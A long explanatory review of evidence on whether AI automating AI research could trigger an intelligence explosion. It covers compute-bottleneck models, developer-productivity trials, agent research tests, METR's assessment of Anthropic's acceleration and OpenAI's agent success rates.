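Other estimates are mostly above 1. Ho and Whitfill got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from historical data on three subfields of AI research, in a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI that Chan and colleagues rely on. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also concluded that software progress could accelerate once AI does the research, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). These results are not all independent, because Eth and Davidson, and later Davidson and Houlden, drew heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. According to Whitfill and Wu, a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found it possible that returns are high enough, though the evidence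 is imperfect and varies by field.

All these estimates also come from years when companies were adding both chips and researchers. Gundlach and colleagues argue that bigger training runs produced much of the measured gain in algorithms. If they are right, crediting that gain to researchers overestimates r for a period in which only research labor grows.

### Experiments need chips

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Epoch AI estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other development work, and only 10% to final training runs. If AI increased the supply of researchers a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, most of the researchers might be waiting for chips to run their experiments on.

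How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity function. With equal weights on computing power K and labor L, research effort is

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If K and L both start at 1, R is also 1. If only L then increases and the exponent ρ (rho) is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero. Even unlimited labor leaves only the first term, so R can't exceed (½)^(1/ρ). This ceiling is 2 for ρ = −1 and 2⁵, or 32, for ρ = −0.2. At ρ = 0 the function becomes √(K × L), which has no ceiling.

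| AI labor, with chips fixed | Effort at ρ = −1 | Effort at ρ = −0.2 | Effort at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 times | 24 times | 1,000 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 32 times | Unlimited |

A bottleneck therefore rules out unlimited acceleration but may still allow a large speedup. With ρ at −0.2 and λ at 0.5, the maximum effort of 32 would make software improve 5.7 times as fast. With ρ at −1, software would improve only 1.4 times as fast.

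If effort has any ceiling, r above 1 is also not enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Once extra labor stops adding effort, progress can keep speeding up only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because if it were true, a fixed human workforce would have been enough to start an explosion. Even at ρ = 0, where effort has no ceiling, effort with equal weights grows only with the square root of labor, so r must be above 2.

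### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If substitution is easy, the companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee.

The simplest version of the model put the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, which equals 1/(1 − ρ), at 2.58. Any value above 1 means that compute and labor can replace each other well enough for extra labor to keep adding to research effort, so by this estimate a lack of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

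The second version assumes that useful experiments must be close in size to the best current models. As those models grew, the cost of each experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

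The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second result, because it amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The first version uses better data, but if it were right, the estimate should have stayed roughly the same when the size of training runs was added to the calculation, and it didn't. Both versions also describe a period when chips were becoming more plentiful relative to people. Automated research would make chips scarcer relative to the labor available, and the change would be far more abrupt.

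Eth and Davidson respond to the bottleneck argument by saying that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a company could run more of them on the same chips. Their response depends on researchers being able to keep learning from experiments on models of a fixed ability level. If every experiment has to be near the frontier, the company can run no more of them than before, because better algorithms also raise the frontier.

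The disagreement is therefore about how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, and Chan and colleagues think further research could make such predictions more accurate. Whitfill and Wu point out that a one-time gain in the number of experiments would not be enough. If experiments a thousandth of full size are informative, a company can run a thousand times as many, but the growth in labor soon outpaces that increase too. AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

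Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found mostly algorithms of this kind because they expected to have more chips, and that they might find algorithms that also help in smaller runs if they looked.

Human labor and training time may constrain AI research, as well as chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out compute bottlenecks and considers research tasks that only humans can do. Cheaper AI adds labor to the tasks AI can already do, while more capable AI reduces the number that still need a person. If the tasks are complements, meaning that more work on one can't make up for too little on another, capability gains matter more as AI labor becomes abundant. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the delay before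 an improvement in AI makes research more productive. Large training runs can take three months or more, so even a strong feedback loop may work slowly unless developers can improve a model without retraining it.

### The warning from Hinton, Bengio and others

Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026. It has more than 20 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

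An intelligence explosion here means AI compressing years of its own progress into months or less, which does not require growth without limit. According to one calculation based on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that r stays at those levels and that no other bottleneck appears.

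The waiting time is also sensitive to the other assumptions. In the basic equation, with β at 1 and software initially improving threefold a year, a tenfold speedup takes about 11 months if r is 1.9 and about four years if r is 1.2. Faster initial progress would shorten both times.

Chan and colleagues write that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They are less confident that an explosion would follow, saying only that preliminary evidence suggests one is possible. They call the evidence on compute mixed and say that direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs is lacking. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labor, because outsiders need those figures to estimate r.

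They also accept that present AI has not reached the threshold for an explosion, citing the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues.

### How strong the feedback is now

The basic equation assumes that research effort rises in proportion to software quality. Research effort may rise much less if AI does only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by two further numbers: how much AI's capabilities rise with better algorithms, and how much research effort rises with those capabilities. If the product is above 1, acceleration sustains itself.

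They measure capabilities in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In past data, each doubling of training compute came with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume the same for each doubling of algorithmic efficiency. If r is 1, research effort must also double for every 4.5 points gained, or grow by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

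The actual figure seems to be lower than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, whereas 15% per point would have produced more than a ninefold gain. The true figure is probably below 9%, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because labor is only one input to research.

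But the threshold is as uncertain as the measurement. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho estimated in 2026, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7% per point, so the same 9% would be enough. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year, r is lower than calculated and the threshold is higher.

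Acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose that training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute for that process to nothing, the total would fall only by half. AI might also keep getting better at checkable work, including optimising its own code, without improving as quickly at other work in the economy. But the calculation leaves out revenue from better AI, which lets companies buy more chips and could strengthen the feedback.

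Cunningham and Whitfill call the calculation in their note for METR "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They expect the gain per point to keep rising, as it did between earlier generations of models. They have almost no direct evidence for that gain, because uplift studies usually compare people working with AI to people working without it, while the equation requires the difference between working with one model and with a slightly better one.

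## Experiments on how much AI helps programmers and researchers

Most forecasts of AGI within a few years depend on AI speeding up research now, while people still do much of it. The AI Futures Project has begun using this speedup, called uplift, as one of its anchors for estimating when an automated coder will arrive. The easiest way to measure uplift is to ask people, as Anthropic does in polls of its staff, but programmers who finish a job with AI can only guess how long it would have taken without it. A randomised trial assigns AI to people or tasks at random, so the difference between the two groups is a fair estimate of AI's effect.

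Early trials mostly found gains. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers the same programming task. Those with AI features took about 21% less time, though the confidence interval was wide. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) describes three company trials with 4,867 developers, who completed 26% more tasks when AI suggested code as they typed.

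Each design has a weakness. A set exercise needs little of the background knowledge that real projects require, and the number of finished tasks can rise simply because people split their work into smaller pieces.

### METR's trial with early-2025 tools

METR designed a trial to avoid both problems and published the results in July 2025 in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers listed real jobs, such as bug fixes and new features, in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They predicted how long each job would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that job. Because they had already defined the jobs, they could not improve the result by splitting up their work afterwards. They completed 246 jobs,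 averaging two hours each, and earned $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected to take 24% less time, and after the trial they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Specialists who knew the design of the trial had also predicted savings, of 39% among those in economics and 38% among those in machine learning. Although the programmers were wrong about the effect of AI, they were fairly good at judging which jobs would take longest.

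Screen recordings suggest that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: overconfidence in AI, the programmers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of those projects (over a million lines of code on average), unreliable output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. They warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a great deal, and they expected the result to change with better models.

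### The follow-up, and the tasks that developers held back

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

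By then many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off others.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps the last two tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10%.

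Agents also made time harder to measure, because a programmer who works on something else while an agent runs can't easily say how long the agent's task took. Becker and colleagues concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but they called their data very weak evidence of how much. They are considering shorter trials with higher pay, or assigning each person to work entirely with or without AI. The second option would stop people from holding back tasks, but it would make recruitment even harder.

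### Feeling faster and producing more

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about AI's effect on their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. One version asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, an employer would have to hire to replace them.

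How much AI speeds up a task differs from how much value it adds, because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken 20 hours by hand. If the dashboard hardly matters and the researcher would never have built it without AI, this twentyfold speedup adds very little to the project.

Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

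Nobody knows how to correct such self-reported time savings. In the 2025 trial, perceived savings exceeded measured savings by about 40 percentage points, but the trial covered 16 programmers using older tools, and METR knows of no other study that measured both in the same people. Subtracting 40 points from the results of a 2026 poll would therefore be arbitrary.

### From code to finished software

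Field studies avoid the recruitment problem by using companies' ordinary records, but they don't assign AI use at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured this target in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the earlier 21.2.

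Other things changed at the company over those months, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to co-workers in the same month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. Their main estimate is that, at the April 2026 level of AI use, output was 1.46 times its earlier level. Two other methods, which compare developers who had started using AI only with those who had not yet started, give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither of them statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods miss much of an effect that grows over time.

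Programmers do not seem to have inflated their pull request counts to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and longer hours explain at most a fifth of the extra pull requests. But the company had unusually good conditions for AI, including no limits on spending, so He and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound for the industry. Even at this company, the gain was 44% in repositories started since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, which is consistent with the slowdown METR found on mature projects.

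*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a much larger study, compares successive stages of software production using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved bundles of related changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer raised the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone raised it to 180%. The table shows the combined effect of all three kinds of tool.

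| Measure of output | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in most of the four online stores they examined, but total use of new apps did not rise. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them.

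### Why the gains shrink

Much of the explanation is that writing code is only one part of making software. Suppose coding takes 40 days of a 100-day project, and AI makes it ten times as fast. Coding now takes 4 days and everything else still takes 60, so the project takes 64 days and is about 1.6 times as fast. In general, if coding is a share c of the work and becomes s times as fast,

speedup of the whole project = 1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

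Even if coding took no time at all, this project would still take 60 days and be less than 1.7 times as fast.

Producing more code can also lengthen code review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 companies, found that agents increased the amount of code but review became a bottleneck. Companies produced 30% more lines of code, while the average time to review and accept a pull request rose from 7 days to 10.5, according to TechRadar (*AI agents are great at writing new code*). UA.News (*AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*) reports that reviewers asked for changes almost twice as often, and that companies did not complete significantly more planned tasks or features. If the extra code in the 100-day project added six days of review, the speedup would fall from 1.6 to 1.4.

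Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. In the previous section's formula for chips and labor, this corresponds to ρ = −3. With equal weights, even unlimited AI output would raise the result of one stage by only about 26%.

Companies can also ease the bottleneck by automating review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84% over the study, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though that measure would miss faults nobody had noticed.

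These studies measure commercial software, but AI research has different bottlenecks. Code for an internal experiment doesn't need customers, but someone has to choose the experiment and a computer has to run it. If AI also halved the other 60 days of the hypothetical project, the whole project would be 2.9 times as fast instead of 1.6. Large gains in AI research therefore require AI to help with more than the code.

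### Agents with unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. The agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' human authors, who had spent months on the same questions, could judge the results in detail. One question was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and controlled. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have shifted. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models and a separate allowance for graphics chips.

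The researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who gave a prediction about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents lacked judgement. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. When AI reviewers kept finding serious faults in the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again, although each finished with more than half of its $3,000 budget left.

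Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and saw most of the same failures. This time the agent used up its budget in just over two days. It spent most of it trying out ideas and had little left to test the best one properly.

Two case studies can't establish how often agents succeed. Agents that could answer 30% of such questions well enough for publication would still fail on both about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%). The detailed records are more informative than the scores because they show agents with working experiments and money left making poor decisions about what to do next. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations.

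There are reasons to discount the result. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they published the reviews so that others can check their interpretation. They also could not test what was then Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

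Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of an AI company's progress depends on open-ended research like this. Agents have already beaten human experts at some tasks with a clear score, such as making a small language model train faster. If most progress comes from such tasks, agents that can't write an acceptable conference paper could still speed up AI development a great deal.

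## Records from inside the AI companies

Only an AI company's own records can show directly how much AI speeds up its research as a whole. In 2026, outsiders got their first detailed look at some of them. Anthropic let METR examine its research data for 11 weeks, and OpenAI published two accounts of how often its agents finish the work its researchers give them. Anthropic's models now seem to improve about twice as fast as before, and AI is probably the main reason. But OpenAI's agents still fail more than half the time on tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

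### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and headcount, counts of the code employees produced, and internal staff surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees, but did not try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

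The published part of the case rests on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a document on the model's tests and risks. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October.

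The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, which leaves out the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate of 1.9 also depends on the assumption that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as one lower down, which Lewis disputed.

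The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low and hid some early progress, the baseline was too slow. A baseline 20% faster would reduce the estimate from 1.9 to about 1.6.

A forecaster also needs to know whether progress has sped up lastingly or scores have risen only once. Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, Mythos, in 2026, and a larger model can raise scores once without changing the pace afterwards. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that one could argue for a single step of this kind from the public models alone, but the unreleased models continue the faster climb. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump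 at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data quite well, which would make the lasting acceleration real but smaller than 1.9.

### What made Anthropic faster

METR had not expected a clear acceleration. Improvements get harder to find, and AI progress depends heavily on computing power, so a company would need a large increase in some other input to double its pace.

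The first possible explanation for the acceleration was training compute. Steady growth in compute produces a steady rise in scores, so compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster at about the same time. METR had Anthropic's training-compute figures for many parts of model development, and it is confident that no such speedup caused the acceleration.

METR is much less certain how much of the current acceleration comes from AI. It guesses about 80%. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now try far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

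More experiments also need more chips, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, observes that METR did not rule out faster growth in the compute used for research. The argument uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of research labor, the company has twice as many ideas to test, so it has good reason to double its research compute too. Progress then becomes 2^0.55 × 2^0.45, or 2 times as fast. The extra labor alone would have made it only 2^0.55, or about 1.5 times as fast. Tadepalli therefore splits METR's 80% between AI and research compute in the ratio 55 to 45, which attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. The other 20% remains unexplained, as in METR's estimate.

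This calculation assumes that Anthropic could buy more research compute, or take it from other uses, at a constant price. If the price rose steeply, the company would have added less compute, and AI's share of the credit would be larger. Tadepalli estimates that this share would reach 80% only if the cost of an extra unit of compute rose about 2.5-fold each time the amount doubled. The amount of research compute Anthropic added is also Tadepalli's inference from what a sensible company would do, not an actual figure.

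According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano similarly find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because companies also spend money on staff and experiments.

Part of this dispute is about whether to credit AI with gains that came from extra compute. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, METR could fairly credit AI with the result. But forecasters still need to separate the effect of better models from the effect of more compute. Better models may keep making researchers more productive at little extra cost, whereas research shares a limited supply of chips with training and customers, and that supply cannot grow this fast for long.

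### Polls, lines of code and the automation index

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR does. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji on how much faster AI made their work. In October, the average answer for the best internal model was about 12 times, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

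The second reason explains only part of the gap. Under Greenblatt's formula, 12 times as much labor with no additional chips would make progress 12^0.55, or 3.9, times as fast, which is above the top of METR's plausible range. Either the employees overestimate their speed, or extra labor adds less to progress than Greenblatt assumes.

Counts of code avoid the problem of self-report. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated what this implies for researchers' total output, since they do much besides coding. In every economic model he used, coding agents alone more than doubled that output. He calls this his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. His calculation also assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that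 AI tools increase lines of code far more than commits, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposed that developers report the share of AI research and development that AI carries out, how they oversee their agents, and how they divide up their compute. By Anthropic's own count, Claude "led" 26% of this research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude still worked under human supervision when it led, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

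Readers could take the figure to mean that AI works more independently than METR found. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described early signs of such contributions. The figure and METR's findings can both be right if Claude mostly leads the more routine work. In that case, a simple count of the work Claude leads would rise well before AI could replace a leading researcher.

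### The redactions and the August risk report

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions but not what had been removed. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

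The redactions matter most for the assessment's forecast, because outsiders can't check it for mistakes. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. But it is not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the causes of the speedup are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the dangers METR worries about. He said that many of METR's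 conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". Naam called the secrecy irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress.

McCandlish's argument is reasonable for a list of successful training methods but weaker for totals, such as how fast research compute has grown. Outsiders could use those totals to help test the 80% figure, and rivals would learn little from them about what to do. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had commercial reasons to control what investors and competitors learned.

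An earlier document, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, gave more detail in its private version than in its public one. The public version acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, but put the gain at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company considered more likely too high than too low, though it also wrote that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

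Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic reaches it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), interprets METR's assessment as evidence that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

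None of the measurements described here is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, or even from 1.6, so Anthropic could largely choose its wording. Its February report had also presented evidence poorly. METR (2026) found that the report's employee survey was too small and too vaguely worded to show much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind.

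### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI has published more detail about what its agents can do than METR did about Anthropic's, but less about its overall pace. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

These are real requests from OpenAI's researchers, so nobody designed them to be easy to score. In the method OpenAI described in September, an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and counted only tasks whose true outcome it could establish. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long they would take a person, whereas METR times people on most of its shorter tasks. A task could count as a success even if a person had helped, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour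 tasks in the first half of the year involved at least one human intervention. The November figures use an updated method and cover tasks that agents complete on their own.

The figures behind the average differ greatly between kinds of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with others from the same report that are relayed in Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, and in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

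| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

Some of the improvement since March may come from how researchers use agents rather than from better models. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). This could raise the success rate if researchers hand over more of the work they have learned agents do well, or lower it if they come to trust agents enough to try them on harder problems.

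OpenAI's researchers are using agents far more. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used over $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. By October, each researcher's agents were doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour working days every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, though OpenAI had more computing power by then.

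OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. On the simplest reading, a team willing to lose 40% of its headcount thinks 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without. That would make each person about 1.7 times as productive, far below the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's polls. People probably think harder about giving up colleagues than about an emoji vote, although OpenAI's question was hypothetical too.

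People still supply most of the important ideas. When OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers named the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they credited all of them to people. The pretraining researchers said the same of GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea came from a person but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. One of the researchers interviewed had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

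### Naam's comparison with benchmark trends

Ramez Naam argues that such records refute the most alarming charts. Google DeepMind published a chart similar to OpenAI's when it announced Gemini 4 Argon, though for only one period. Naam calculates from the two companies' data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI.

Naam compares these with the time horizons that benchmarks imply. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon doubles for about every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so an index score can be used to estimate a horizon that hasn't been measured. This method predicts about six hours for Google's agents, which Naam finds is 41 times too long, and almost nine hours for OpenAI's, which he finds is 33 times too long. He adds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than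 either METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicted.

His figure of 16 minutes is already generous, because he raised the success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for times when the agent's tools break. He says the uncertainty does not much change his conclusions.

OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. The calculation below draws METR's S-shaped curve through the two figures for each month. It treats the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints of the two groups) and does not adjust for impossible requests.

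| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 months |

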